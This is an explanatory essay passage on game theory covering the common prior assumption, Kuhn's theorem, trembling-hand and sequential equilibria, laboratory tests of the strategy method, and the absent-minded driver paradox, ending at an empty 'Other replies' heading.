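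Even a successful argument of this kind might not be enough for Aumann's 1976 theorem. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* points out that the usual motivation supports only the claim that rational people update on a common prior, not that they know what this prior is, let alone that it is common knowledge.

### The exchange between Gul and Aumann

These arguments all assume that it makes sense to ask what the players' priors are. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, questioned this by distinguishing two readings of the model. On the first, there was an earlier time when the players had no private information and held the prior. On the second, the model describes only what the players believe now, what they believe about each other's beliefs, and so on. If player 1 has always been type A, type B is in the model only because player 2 does not know this, and a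 prior over A and B is not a belief that anyone used to hold. Gul calls such priors "artifacts of a notational device" in a passage that Hédoin quotes.

Gul argued that on this second reading the earlier stage is meaningless, and so are the common prior assumption and the conclusion Aumann drew from it. If the earlier stage was real, the assumption has a meaning, but it becomes a strong factual claim about what people once believed. The players would also have held probabilities about their own future choices, which Gul thought problematic. *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* calls this reading "distinctively non-Bayesian".

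Hédoin reports that Aumann replied with a model in which players receive information over time. If players with the same information always have the same probabilities, and they update by Bayes' rule, they have a common prior. The starting point may be hypothetical, because arguments from axioms routinely rely on "artificial situations that never existed". Hédoin objects that the condition about players with the same information is little more than the common prior assumption itself. The objection seems right, in that Aumann's reply does not give a doubter much reason to accept the assumption. The reply does give the assumption a meaning, as a claim about what the players would believe if they had the same information.

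### A common prior as a fact about present beliefs

Another way to answer Gul is to define a common prior without mentioning the past. Hellman and Pintér give an example with five possible states. Player 1 learns whether the state is among the first three or the last two, and player 2 learns whether it is among the first two or the last three. Suppose player 2 began by giving each state probability 1/5, while player 1 gave the first three 1/6 each and the last two 1/4 each. Once informed, each considers the states they still think possible equally likely, as if both had started by giving every state 1/5. They act on their present beliefs, which have a common prior even though their actual priors differed.

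Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, look for a property of present beliefs that is equivalent to having a common prior. If everyone's beliefs are common knowledge, a common prior means that the beliefs are identical. With private information, the players' beliefs cannot all be identical, so Bonanno and Nehring require equality only for the aspects of those beliefs that are common knowledge. An aspect might be the probability of an event, the expected value of a payment, or the best act given those beliefs.

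Players' beliefs can differ in a commonly known way without the players disagreeing. For example, if player 2 has seen how a coin landed and player 1 has not, it is common knowledge that only player 2 is certain of the result. Bonanno and Nehring exclude such cases by requiring that whenever two beliefs share an aspect, every mixture of them shares it too. Being certain fails this condition, because an even mixture of certainty about heads and certainty about tails gives each a probability of one half.

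They prove that two players have a common prior, in a weak sense, exactly when no aspect of their beliefs is commonly known to differ. An example of Gul's shows why probabilities of events are not enough. Player 1 knows whether it is raining. Player 2 does not, and gives rain a probability of either 0.4 or 0.5. Whatever the weather, player 1 thinks these two equally likely. There is no event about which the players agree to disagree, and yet they have no common prior. The disagreement appears when one considers an asset with these payments:

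| | Player 2 gives rain 0.4 | Player 2 gives rain 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rain | 0 | 0.22 |
| No rain | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Player 1 expects 0.11 from the asset in either weather, and player 2 expects 0.12 from it with either belief. All of this is common knowledge, so both players would expect to gain if player 2 bought the asset from player 1 for 0.115.

For two players, this answers Gul's complaint that nobody knows what they would be accepting. With more players, the corresponding condition is that no set of payments adding up to zero gives everyone a positive expected gain. Each player then evaluates a different payment, so the condition no longer amounts to equal beliefs, and Bonanno and Nehring are not sure that it makes sense without an earlier stage. A common prior in the weak sense can also give the players' actual beliefs probability zero. To exclude this, they also require that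 everyone's beliefs are correct and that this is commonly believed, which rationality alone does not guarantee.

Lipman shows that asking people about their beliefs could reveal little about whether they share a common prior. For any finite number of levels of belief about belief, some model with a common prior matches the players' beliefs up to that level. In finite models, the only condition is that no player rules out something that another considers possible.

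The asset worth 1 or 2 illustrates the construction. To match two levels, suppose there are eight equally likely states, with the asset worth 1 in L1 to L4 and 2 in H1 to H4. The owner learns only which of the groups {L1, L2, H1}, {L3, L4, H2} and {H3, H4} contains the true state. The buyer learns only which of {L1, H1, H2}, {L2, H3, H4} and {L3, L4} contains it. In state L1, the owner expects 4/3 and the buyer 5/3, as before, and each is certain of what the other expects. But the owner cannot exclude L2, where the buyer would think it possible that the owner knows the asset is worth 2.

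This remote possibility removes the gains from a sale at 3/2. An owner who knows that the state is H3 or H4 will not sell. A buyer who knows only that the state is L2, H3 or H4 can therefore buy only in L2, where the asset is worth 1, and so refuses. Repeating this reasoning leaves L1 and H1 as the only states in which both might agree, and there the asset is worth 3/2 on average, so neither gains.

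Hellman and Samet found that beliefs with a common prior are rare when the set of states is fixed. Lipman adds new states, which lets models with a common prior come as close as one likes to any beliefs. He also warns that models with similar beliefs in this sense may not produce similar behaviour. With the original beliefs, for example, both sides would trade at a price of 3/2 and expect to gain.

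### What ex ante optimality means without an earlier stage

Equilibrium can still be defined without a stage before players learn their types, because a strategy that chooses the best act for each type also maximizes the weighted average of the types' expected payoffs, for any positive weights.

The weights matter when a plan makes one type worse off and another better off. Suppose a plan lowers type A's payoff by 1 and raises type B's by 3. Its average effect is positive if the weight on A is below 3/4, but player 1's beliefs are compatible with every weighting. Neither type needs a weighting to evaluate the plan, since each knows which type it is.

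A common prior does fix the weights on a player's types. Hellman and Samet, extending a result of Harsanyi's, show that there can be only one common prior when nothing narrower than the whole set of states can be common knowledge. But if there was no earlier stage, the weights reflect what the other players think. Myerson's seller is weak with probability 0.5 because the buyer believes so. The contract signed in advance was worth 17.5 to each trader ex ante and cost a strong seller 2.5. A seller who has always been strong never had the prospect of 17.5, so it cannot have been a reason for that seller to accept the contract.

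Aumann gives a reason for players to consider types they know they are not. The other players do not know which signal a player received, so the player must view the whole situation as an outside observer would to predict what they will do. This explains why a strategy must cover every type, but it does not show that a player should do what is best on average across those types. An updateless agent, which may rate policies from a purely hypothetical earlier viewpoint, would do so. The average is a real expectation for someone who designs a contract or a law without knowing who will use it.

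Without a common prior, ex ante agreement is weaker evidence that a plan is good. Players 1 and 2 both approve of their bet on whether their types match, before and after they learn their types, but the bet only moves money between them. Under any single distribution over the four pairs of types, their expected gains sum to zero.

Bonanno and Nehring extend the problem to a single person by reinterpreting their players as one person at different dates. If this person has perfect recall, having a common prior across dates amounts to updating by Bayes' rule. A person who forgets has no well-defined prior to update. Bonanno and Nehring propose that such a person's beliefs are consistent over time if there is no aspect of them that the person recognises, at every date, as differing between dates.

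## One player acting through several agents

A person who forgets is in much the same position as a team whose members cannot talk to each other. Piccione and Rubinstein trace this comparison to a 1957 paper by John Isbell, which treats a forgetful decision maker as an organisation whose agents share the same goal, each act at a different point, and follow instructions given in advance. Together, these instructions are the organisation's strategy. Choosing them all at once can give a better result than letting each agent decide separately, even though the agents have no conflict of interest.

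### One coin or two

Ruth and Sam play as a team against an opponent. Each partner privately picks heads or tails, and the opponent guesses a side. The team wins if the partners' picks match and the opponent guessed the other side. If the partners always picked heads, an opponent who knew this would always guess heads, so the partners need to be unpredictable.

Suppose the partners toss one coin beforehand and both pick the side it shows. Their picks always match, and the opponent, who has not seen the coin, guesses wrong half the time, so the team wins with probability 1/2 whatever the opponent does. No plan guarantees more, because an opponent who guesses at random is right half the time whatever the partners pick.

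Now suppose they cannot share a coin. Ruth picks heads with probability p, and Sam independently picks heads with probability q. The team wins with probability pq if the opponent guesses tails and (1 − p)(1 − q) if the opponent guesses heads. The product of these two probabilities is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so they cannot both be above 1/4. The team can guarantee at most 1/4, which it achieves when Ruth and Sam each toss a fair coin.

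In game theory, the shared coin is a mixed strategy, which randomly draws a whole strategy once, at the start. The two separate coins are a behavioural strategy, which makes a separate random draw at each information set. The shared coin helps because each partner learns from it what the other is doing. It needs no enforcement, because if it shows heads and Ruth expects Sam to pick heads, she wins half the time by picking heads and never by picking tails. The thesis *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* shows more generally that without perfect recall, a mixed strategy can carry information that no behavioural strategy can.

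If only separate draws are allowed, the game has no equilibrium. Against an opponent who guesses both sides equally often, the partners should settle on one side for certain, but then the opponent should always guess that side. If the opponent favours one side, both partners should pick the other, and the opponent should then switch to it. The gap between shared and separate draws also depends on there being an opponent. Isbell proved that someone facing only chance never gains by randomising at information sets, except under absentmindedness, where the same decision can come up twice without the person knowing which time it is.

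### Kuhn's theorem

Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that players with perfect recall lose nothing by randomising separately at each information set. For every mixed strategy, such a player has an outcome-equivalent behavioural strategy, meaning one that gives every possible ending of the game the same probability, whatever the other players do.

Sandholm (2019), in *Lecture Notes on Game Theory and Information Economics*, explains how to construct it. At each information set, consider only the pure strategies (those with no randomness) that do not themselves prevent play from getting there. The behavioural strategy should choose act a with probability

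P(strategies that allow this information set and choose a) / P(strategies that allow this information set).

If the denominator is zero, any probabilities will do.

In one of Sandholm's examples, a player chooses L or R, and R ends the game. After L, the opponent can end the game or let the player choose again, between l and r. The player's mixed strategy has these probabilities:

| | l at the later choice | r at the later choice |
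| --- | --- | --- |
| L at the start | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| R at the start | 1/12 | 1/4 |

The player starts with L with probability 2/3. Only the strategies in the top row allow the later choice, so the probability of l at that choice is (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2. If the opponent lets the game continue, the player chooses L and then l with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, as under the mixed strategy. Including the bottom row would make the probability of l equal to 5/12, and the product would no longer be 1/3.

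The construction works because a player with perfect recall made the same earlier choices on every path to a given information set. The probabilities along a path are therefore each conditional on the player's own earlier choices, and they multiply to give the probability of the whole sequence:

P(a) × P(b | a) × P(c | a, b) = P(a, b, c).

This fails when we treat Ruth and Sam as one player. Sam has a single information set because he can't see whether Ruth picked heads or tails. Neither plan prevents him from moving, so the formula assigns probability 1/2 to his picking heads, and the same to Ruth's. Each of the four combinations of picks then has probability 1/4, whereas with the shared coin, two heads and two tails each had probability 1/2. If Sam could see Ruth's pick, he would have two information sets, and the formula would have him pick heads for certain after heads and tails for certain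 after tails, which reproduces the shared coin's probabilities.

In *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, Foo and Schipper (2026) point out that Kuhn also proved the converse, which most textbooks leave out: if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural strategy, the game must have perfect recall. They extend the theorem to players who have not thought of some of the possible moves. Perfect recall is still enough for equivalence, as long as players do not invent a false past to explain their current position. The converse needs the much stronger condition that players never become aware of anything new during play. In *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2022) prove both directions for games in which acts vary continuously, such as offers of any size.

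### Agents whose hands tremble

Kuhn's theorem concerns what a player can bring about and does not address whether the player would want to carry out each step. Reinhard Selten used agents to study that question. Kuhn had mentioned agents, one for each information set, but Heymann and colleagues note that they were not central to his theory. They are central to Selten's *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (1974), which appeared in a journal the following year. In the agent form of a game, each information set belongs to a separate player who has the original player's payoffs. Selten's posterior-lottery model had similarly split a player into types.

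Selten wanted to exclude equilibria that depend on unreasonable choices at points that play never reaches. Selten's earlier concept, now called subgame perfection, did this only for parts of the tree that could be separate games. Selten conceded in the abstract that calling it "perfect" had been premature. The new concept assumes that every agent may "tremble", so each available act has at least a tiny probability of being chosen by mistake. Play can then reach every information set, so every agent has a reason to choose well. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if, for at least one pattern of such mistakes, it is the limit of equilibria with those mistakes as their probabilities shrink to zero.

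The result can depend on whether mistakes affect single acts or whole strategies. In another of Sandholm's examples, player 1 can either pass or end the game at once with payoffs of 2 for player 1 and 4 for player 2. If player 1 passes, player 2 can end the game with 1 each or pass back, and player 1 then chooses between 3 each and 0 each. In one Nash equilibrium, player 1 ends the game at once because player 2 would otherwise end it with 1 each. This is unreasonable, since player 2 could pass back and expect player 1 to choose 3 each.

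Trembles over whole strategies do not rule out this equilibrium. Suppose that "pass, then choose 0 each" is at least twice as likely a mistake as "pass, then choose 3 each". If player 1 passes, player 2 expects at most 1/3 × 3 = 1 from passing back, so ending the game is at least as good. In the agent form, player 1's two agents make mistakes independently, so a mistaken pass by the first is no evidence about the second, who will almost certainly choose 3 each. Player 2 therefore passes back, which rules out the unreasonable equilibrium.

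Independent trembles can also lead to the odd result that a weakly dominated strategy is trembling-hand perfect in the agent form. Suppose that player 1 can hand a task to player 2 or keep it for later, and that both get 1 if the person with the task does it and 0 otherwise. Keeping the task and doing it guarantees 1. Handing it over is weakly dominated because it is never better than this, and is worse if player 2 doesn't do the task. Yet handing it over can be trembling-hand perfect in the agent form if player 1's first agent thinks the later agent is more likely to slip than player 2.

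Eric van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium (1984) avoids this by having players allow for other people's future mistakes but not their own. It never uses a strategy that is weakly dominated in the table of whole strategies. But Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, point out that it can use one that is weakly dominated in the agent form, and propose a refinement that avoids both kinds of dominated strategy. The underlying disagreement is whether players should predict their own future behaviour the way they predict other players'.

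### A trap for agents with the same goal

Now suppose Ruth and Sam have no opponent. Each chooses left or right without seeing the other's choice. The team earns 2 if both choose right, 1 if both choose left and 0 otherwise. The ex ante optimal plan is for both to choose right. But if the plan is for both to choose left, neither can do better by switching alone, because that would lower the team's earnings from 1 to 0. Both choosing left is therefore an equilibrium of the agent form, although it earns half as much as the optimal plan.

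Trembles, or small chances of a mistake, do not remove the equilibrium in which Ruth and Sam both choose left. If Sam chooses right with probability q, Ruth expects 2q from choosing right and 1 − q from choosing left, so she should switch to right only if q is above 1/3. Piccione and Rubinstein use a similar problem to show how one forgetful person could be trapped. The person chooses left now because they expect to choose left later, and later chooses left because they believe they did so before.

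A player with perfect recall who makes one choice on Monday and the other on Tuesday can avoid getting stuck choosing left both times. On Tuesday they remember Monday's choice and match it, because matching right gives 2 instead of 0 and matching left gives 1 instead of 0. On Monday they can foresee this, so they choose right.

Memory alone would not be enough. Suppose the person plans to choose left on Monday and left on Tuesday whatever happened on Monday. Changing only the Tuesday choice that follows right on Monday makes no difference to the payoff as evaluated on Monday, because the plan never leads there. If the person did reach that point, however, the change would raise the payoff from 0 to 2. The plan is ruled out only if the person must choose optimally at every information set, including those the plan does not reach.

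Together, these two requirements give the one-deviation property. In a finite problem with perfect recall, if no change at a single information set raises the expected payoff from that point on, then no combination of changes does either. To prove this, suppose some combination of changes at several stages raised the expected payoff. The last change does not help at the point where it is made, so the person can leave it out without lowering the expected payoff. The same is then true of the change before it, and so on until only one change is left. That change does not help either, so the combination could not have raised the expected payoff.

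For Ruth and Sam, the proof fails at the last change. When both switch from left to right, Sam switches last. His switch looks harmful on its own because he believes that Ruth has chosen left. As part of the combined change, it is worth 2 because Ruth has already switched, but Sam cannot tell that she has, since his information set is the same in both cases. If he remembered Ruth's choice as his own, her switch would have put him at a different information set, where he would judge his own switch correctly.

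When chance or other players make hidden moves, players need beliefs about where they are in the game. Sandholm cites a proof by Ebbe Hendon and colleagues that the property still holds if players have perfect recall and their beliefs meet one condition. A player who reaches an information set that their own strategy would have avoided must have the same beliefs as if they had meant to reach it.

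The property can fail in problems without an end. Suppose someone gets 1 if they work every day forever and 0 otherwise. Working on one day, or on any finite number of days, is no better than never working, but working every day is. The property holds if choices in the distant future have little effect on the total payoff, for example because the person discounts future payoffs.

The agent form gives all of a player's agents the same payoffs, so any time inconsistency in it comes from what the agents know. Perfect recall does not make Strotz's consumer time-consistent, because the consumer's later selves weigh the same outcomes differently.

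Forgetting can also make the best plan look worth changing. The following example has the same structure as one by Piccione and Rubinstein. The audience at a concert hall is equally likely to want jazz or folk. The manager knows which and can cancel the concert or let it go ahead, in which case the band must choose what to play without knowing what the audience wants. The payoff is 3 for the right music and −6 for the wrong music, while cancelling yields 2 on a jazz night and 1 on a folk night. The best plan is to cancel on jazz nights and have the band play folk on the others, which has an expected payoff of (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5.

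On a jazz night, the manager can think of a better plan for the rest of the evening, which is to hold the concert and have the band play jazz, for a payoff of 3. By Piccione and Rubinstein's definition, this makes the optimal plan time-inconsistent. But if the manager changes only the decision to cancel, the band plays folk and the payoff is −6, so no agent wants to deviate alone. Whether the inconsistency matters depends on whether the manager can send the band new instructions. If so, the band would also learn from them what the audience wants, and the original description of the problem was incomplete.

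### Whether the tree matters

A player who can plan everything in advance may seem to need only the table of whole strategies and their payoffs. The reduced normal form shortens this table by merging strategies that have the same consequences. In the example used for Kuhn's theorem, a player who starts with R never makes the later choice, so the two strategies beginning with R become one. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens argued in 1986 that the reduced normal form contains everything that matters to rational players. On this view, a theory of rational play should treat two trees with the same reduced normal form as the same game.

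Sandholm lists three changes to a tree that leave the reduced table as it was: reversing the order of moves that players make without seeing each other's, adding moves that affect nothing, and merging a player's successive choices into one. Merging choices can affect what some theories predict. In Sandholm's example, a firm can stay out of a rival's market, enter it foolishly or enter it cleverly. The rival sees only whether the firm has entered, and then fights or gives way. The firm's payoff comes first in each cell:

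| | Rival fights | Rival gives way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Enter foolishly | −5, 3 | −5, 2 |
| Enter cleverly | −2, −1 | 2, 1 |

In one tree, the firm decides whether to enter and then how. In the other, it chooses among all three options at once. The two trees have the same payoff table but can differ in their sequential equilibria, a concept David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982. A sequential equilibrium specifies the players' strategies and, at each information set, their beliefs about which point in it they have reached. Every choice must be optimal given those beliefs. The beliefs must also be the limit of those that Bayes' rule would give if players made every possible mistake with a small probability, as these probabilities shrink to zero. In almost all games, sequential equilibrium gives the same strategies as trembling-hand perfection in the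 agent form, and it is easier to use.

When the firm decides in two steps, entering may be a mistake, but a firm that enters will almost certainly enter cleverly, because that is better for it whatever the rival does. The rival must therefore believe that any entry is clever, so it gives way. Knowing this, the firm enters. When the firm decides in one step, foolish entry and clever entry are alternative mistakes at the same decision, and the definition of sequential equilibrium doesn't determine which is more likely. If the rival believes that entry is foolish with probability 2/3 or more, fighting is optimal and the firm stays out. This is a sequential equilibrium of the one-step tree but not of the two-step tree.

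Those who favour the table consider this a defect of sequential equilibrium. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) avoids it by requiring that mistakes be much less likely when they lower the player's payoff more. Entering foolishly always gives the firm at least 3 less than entering cleverly, so the rival concludes that entry was clever and gives way in both trees. More generally, van Damme and, separately, Kohlberg and Mertens proved that every proper equilibrium of the table has the same outcome as some sequential equilibrium of any tree with that table. This result strongly supports the case for the table, because it means that one can use the table alone to find strategies that are rational at every point in the tree.

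Defenders of the tree reply that players can learn about each other during a game, while the table makes it look as if everyone chooses at once. Sandholm answers that players who follow an equilibrium learn nothing important along the way. But this leaves open what they should conclude when someone departs from the equilibrium, as the rival must decide after an unexpected entry. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger add, in *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*, that the tree cannot always be recovered from the reduced table alone. The table therefore loses something, but this doesn't show that rational players would need it.

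The choice of table also matters for theories of less than fully rational players. Battigalli examines a model in which some players choose at random and others respond to players who reason less deeply than they do. The model gives the same predictions for all games with the same full table, but merging strategies can change those predictions. In the example with L and R, a player who picks at random from the four strategies starts with R half the time. If the two strategies beginning with R are merged, a player who picks at random from the remaining three starts with R only a third of the time.

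Kohlberg and Mertens went further and held that removing any strategy equivalent to a random mixture of others should also make no difference. In one of Sandholm's examples, player 1 can take 1 from player 2 for certain. If player 1 declines, each player picks left or right, and player 1 wins 2 from player 2 if they match and loses 2 if they do not. Suppose player 1 also has a third option at this later stage, a lottery that yields the certain 1 with probability p and otherwise plays left. Player 1 could already achieve the same thing by randomising. But the new tree has exactly one sequential equilibrium, and in it player 2 picks left with probability (4 − 3p)/(8 − 4p), which falls from nearly 1/2 to nearly 1/4 as p rises from 0 to 1. No single equilibrium is right for all these trees, so Kohlberg and Mertens had to let a solution be a set of equilibria.

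*Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) continues this approach. It assumes that adding strategically irrelevant strategies or players makes no difference, and that every solution contains a quasi-perfect equilibrium. It proves that in almost all game trees, any theory meeting these conditions must select outcomes that are stable in a sense developed from Kohlberg and Mertens's work.

All this assumes perfect recall. A table that treats Ruth and Sam as one player lists their four combinations of heads and tails, and a mixed strategy over those combinations assumes that they can share a coin. The table does not show whether they can. In their game, the result is 1/2 if they can share a coin and 1/4 if they cannot.

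### Whole plans and single moves in the laboratory

Experimenters can test whether people make the same choices in advance as they do when their turn comes. Under the strategy method, which grew out of a procedure Selten proposed in 1967, participants say in advance what they would do at every point where they might have to move. Under the direct-response method, they choose only when they have to move. The strategy method yields far more data. In one experiment by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, only 5 of 66 first movers let the second mover choose, so direct responses would have provided 5 observations instead of 66.

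Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, surveyed 29 comparisons of the strategy method with direct responses. Sixteen showed no difference, four showed a difference and nine had mixed results. Differences seemed more likely when participants had fewer contingent choices to make. Every treatment effect that appeared with the strategy method also appeared with direct responses, although its size could differ.

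The clearest pattern was that people punished substantially less often when they had to decide in advance. In an earlier experiment by the same two researchers, participants could pay to punish a partner who had acted against their interests. If the partner had also sent a deceptive message, 28% punished under the strategy method and 56% under direct response. If the message had been honest, 12% and 27% did. In a game studied by Jeannette Brosig and colleagues, when punishing a selfish choice was cheap, nobody planned to do it, but 42% did when they actually faced such a choice. When punishment was expensive, few people punished under either method.

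Anger can be only part of the explanation, because kindness can also increase when people know what the other person did before they decide. In an experiment by Marco Casari and Timothy Cason, some participants could pass their money to another person, for whom it grew to 50 units. Recipients returned 12.6 units on average when they knew the money had arrived, but only 7.4 when they decided in advance.

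Most of these experiments used different people for each method, so they do not show individuals abandoning their own plans. Theo Offerman and colleagues collected both a strategy and an actual choice from each participant in a game about cooperation between generations. Three of 31 choices contradicted the participant's own strategy, and this rose to eight of 30 when the experimenters had recommended never cooperating again after a defection. The participants who contradicted their strategies had typically adopted this harsh one and then relented. In the punishment experiments, by contrast, actual choices were harsher than the strategies.

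*Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026) found less of a difference in a much larger experiment, in which more than 8,000 people played simple games online. Planning in advance did not change how often participants rewarded cooperation or rejected unfair offers. It did make them less likely to reward defection or reject fair offers, which the study interprets as a reduction in mistakes. The result for unfair offers does not fit the earlier pattern, since rejecting one is a form of punishment. The neutral wording and online setting may have aroused less anger than a laboratory experiment would.

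Even fully rational people might choose differently under the two methods. Chen and Schonger, in *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II*, point out that the methods would be equivalent if money were the only payoff, but participants care about other things too. A person's decision at one information set can affect how they feel about the outcome at another. For instance, someone who writes down that they would refuse a mean offer may take pride in that refusal even if the actual offer is generous. The payoff after one event then depends on what the plan prescribes for another, as it did for the walker whose friend wanted a promise about the waterproof. Chen and Schonger report that the resulting bias can be substantial.

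## The absent-minded driver

The concert manager wanted to change the best plan after learning what the audience wanted. In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a driver wants to change the best plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. While still in a bar, the driver plans the trip home along a highway with two intersections. Exiting at the first leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), exiting at the second leads home (payoff 4), and passing both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The intersections look alike, and at either one the driver cannot remember whether they have already passed the other. The two therefore form one information set, and the driver must use the same rule at both.

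### The plan and the urge to revise it

Suppose first that the driver cannot randomise. Always exiting yields 0 and always continuing yields 1, so the best plan is to continue. But a driver who follows this plan and comes to an intersection thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting now seems to be worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2. This argument undermines itself, because if it convinces the driver now, it would also have convinced them at the first intersection, and they would have exited there. They must therefore be at the first intersection now, where exiting yields 0.

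The driver can do better by randomising separately at each intersection. If p is the probability of continuing, the plan is worth

V(p) = p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, so the expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Tossing a coin once in the bar would not help, because the driver would then do the same thing at both intersections and never get home.

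On the road, the driver comes to an intersection and gives probability α to its being the first. If they can reset p for the rest of the trip, they expect

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p),

where 4 − 3p is the value of the rule to someone already at the second intersection. The best choice is now p = (7α − 3)/(6α), or zero if that is negative. It equals 2/3 only if α = 1, meaning that the driver is certain that this is the first intersection. But a driver with p = 2/3 reaches the second intersection on two trips out of three, so three out of every five intersections they meet are first ones. With α = 0.6 the formula gives p = 1/3. The driver expects this change to raise the payoff from 1.6 to 1.8, yet a driver who made it at the first intersection would average only 1 per trip, instead of 4/3.

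A driver who had planned on p = 1/3 from the start would also want to change it. Their α would be 0.75, and the formula would give 1/2. Starting from 1/2, it gives 5/12. Repeated revisions converge to p = 4/9, the only value the formula leaves unchanged. Exiting with probability 5/9 is therefore the only time-consistent strategy by Piccione and Rubinstein's definition, but its expected payoff is only 32/27, or about 1.19.

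Piccione and Rubinstein saw this as a conflict between two principles: that people who have made the best plan have no reason to review it unless their information or tastes change, and that people should always maximise their expected payoff given their current beliefs. They called commitment to the ex ante optimal strategy "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but had no firm view on how to resolve the paradox.

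### Counting trips and counting intersections

Even a driver who keeps to the plan seems to become better off by reaching an intersection. The trip is worth 4/3 at the bar but seems to be worth 1.6 at the first intersection, even though the driver was certain to get there. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out that the driver would consider 4/3 a fair price for the trip at the bar but refuse the same offer on the road.

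The two figures differ because one is an average over trips and the other is an average over visits to an intersection. Out of nine typical trips with p = 2/3, three end at the first exit, two end at home and four end at the motel. The total payoff is 0 + 8 + 4 = 12, or 4/3 per trip. The nine trips include fifteen visits, one for each trip that ends at the first exit and two for each of the six better trips. If each visit is credited with the payoff of its whole trip, the better trips count twice, and the total is 0 + 16 + 8 = 24, or 1.6 per visit.

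Such a shift in beliefs can be useful. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry consider a passenger who can buy a $30 lottery ticket at each intersection. Suppose the car leaves the road with probability 1/2 at each intersection, and a ticket pays $100 if the car passes both. At the start, a ticket is worth 1/4 × 100 = $25, so the passenger would not buy one. At an intersection, the passenger believes with probability 2/3 that it is the first. The chance of passing both is then 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, so a ticket is worth about $33 and the passenger buys it. Buying at every intersection gains $5 per trip on average, because the average gain from tickets bought at the second intersection exceeds the average loss from those bought at the first.

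### Two rules for beliefs

These calculations use what Piccione and Rubinstein call consistent beliefs. The probability of being at a particular decision point h in an information set X is

P(h) / Σ P(h′),

where P(h) is the probability that play reaches h, and the sum runs over all the points in X. This is the long-run proportion of visits to X that are visits to h. The formula looks like Bayes' rule, but under absentmindedness the denominator can be greater than one, because one trip can pass through several points in X.

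They also considered another rule, Z-consistency, which gives each complete trip its ex ante probability and divides that probability equally among the trip's visits to X. In the nine trips, each of the three short trips adds 1 to the weight on the first visit and each of the six long trips adds 1/2, so α is 6/9 = 2/3 instead of 0.6. The paradox remains, because a driver with α = 2/3 would want to reset p to 5/12.

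Piccione and Rubinstein thought both rules reasonable but found that the second can lead to bad bets. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a player visits an information set once or twice, and the player always continues. Under the second rule, they give probability 1/2 to being on the short path. They accept a bet that wins $1.10 on the short path and loses $1 on the long one, because they expect to gain 5 cents. But if someone offers the bet at every visit, they win $1.10 half the time and lose $2 the other half, for an average loss of 45 cents. With consistent beliefs, they would give the short path probability 1/3 and refuse.

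Philosophers call this structure the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers wake Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory between wakings. "Thirders" say she should give heads probability 1/3 when she wakes, and "halfers" say 1/2. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2015) warns against settling the dispute with bets, because a strange choice may have causes unrelated to Beauty's beliefs. But it proves that thirders always maximise their ex ante payoff in additive games, where the payoffs from separate decisions add up. Bets are additive, but the driver's problem is not, because the value of continuing at one intersection depends on what the driver does at the other.

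### Controlling only the present act

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) denied that there was any paradox. They argued that a driver at one intersection determines the action there but not at the other intersection, "where he isn't". The driver also knows that whatever reasoning is right at one intersection is right at the other. So the driver should take their behaviour at the other intersection as given and ask whether the planned act is the best one at the current intersection.

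Suppose the driver expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other intersection, so that α is 0.6. Then

- exiting is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 8/5;
- continuing is worth 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 8/5.

The driver is indifferent between exiting and continuing, so they have no reason to abandon the plan. No other plan has this property. If the plan is to continue with probability q, exiting is worth 4q/(1 + q) and continuing is worth (4 − 2q)/(1 + q). These are equal only at q = 2/3. The driver prefers to continue if q is lower and to exit if it is higher.

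The reset calculation gave a different answer because it counts the second intersection twice. It includes the new rule's effect at both intersections for the case where the driver is at the first, then includes the effect at the second again for the case where he is already there. Exiting is the better act at the second intersection, so counting it twice makes exiting look too attractive.

Piccione and Rubinstein had described this approach in their original paper, as the "modified multiself" approach, and credited discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson. It is close to the agent form of the game, except that a single information set can now contain several "twin" selves. They proved that every ex ante optimal strategy passes the modified test in any decision problem. The proof supposes that some act b does better than a prescribed act a at an information set, given consistent beliefs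 and with everything else fixed. Now shift a small probability ε from a to b. Apart from terms in ε² and higher powers, the ex ante payoff changes by

ε × Σ P(h) × (payoff of b at h − payoff of a at h).

Because consistent beliefs are proportional to the probabilities P(h), this sum is positive. The shift therefore raises the ex ante payoff, so the original strategy was not optimal.

The result depends on the driver being able to randomise. If he can only choose "always exit" or "always continue", neither plan passes the test. A driver who always continues would rather exit once, for an expected payoff of 2 instead of 1, and one who always exits would rather continue once, for 4 instead of 0. Aumann and colleagues thought this version uninteresting. Piccione and Rubinstein replied that the paradox is strongest here, and that a definition of rational behaviour should not require people to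 have a randomising device.

### Other replies

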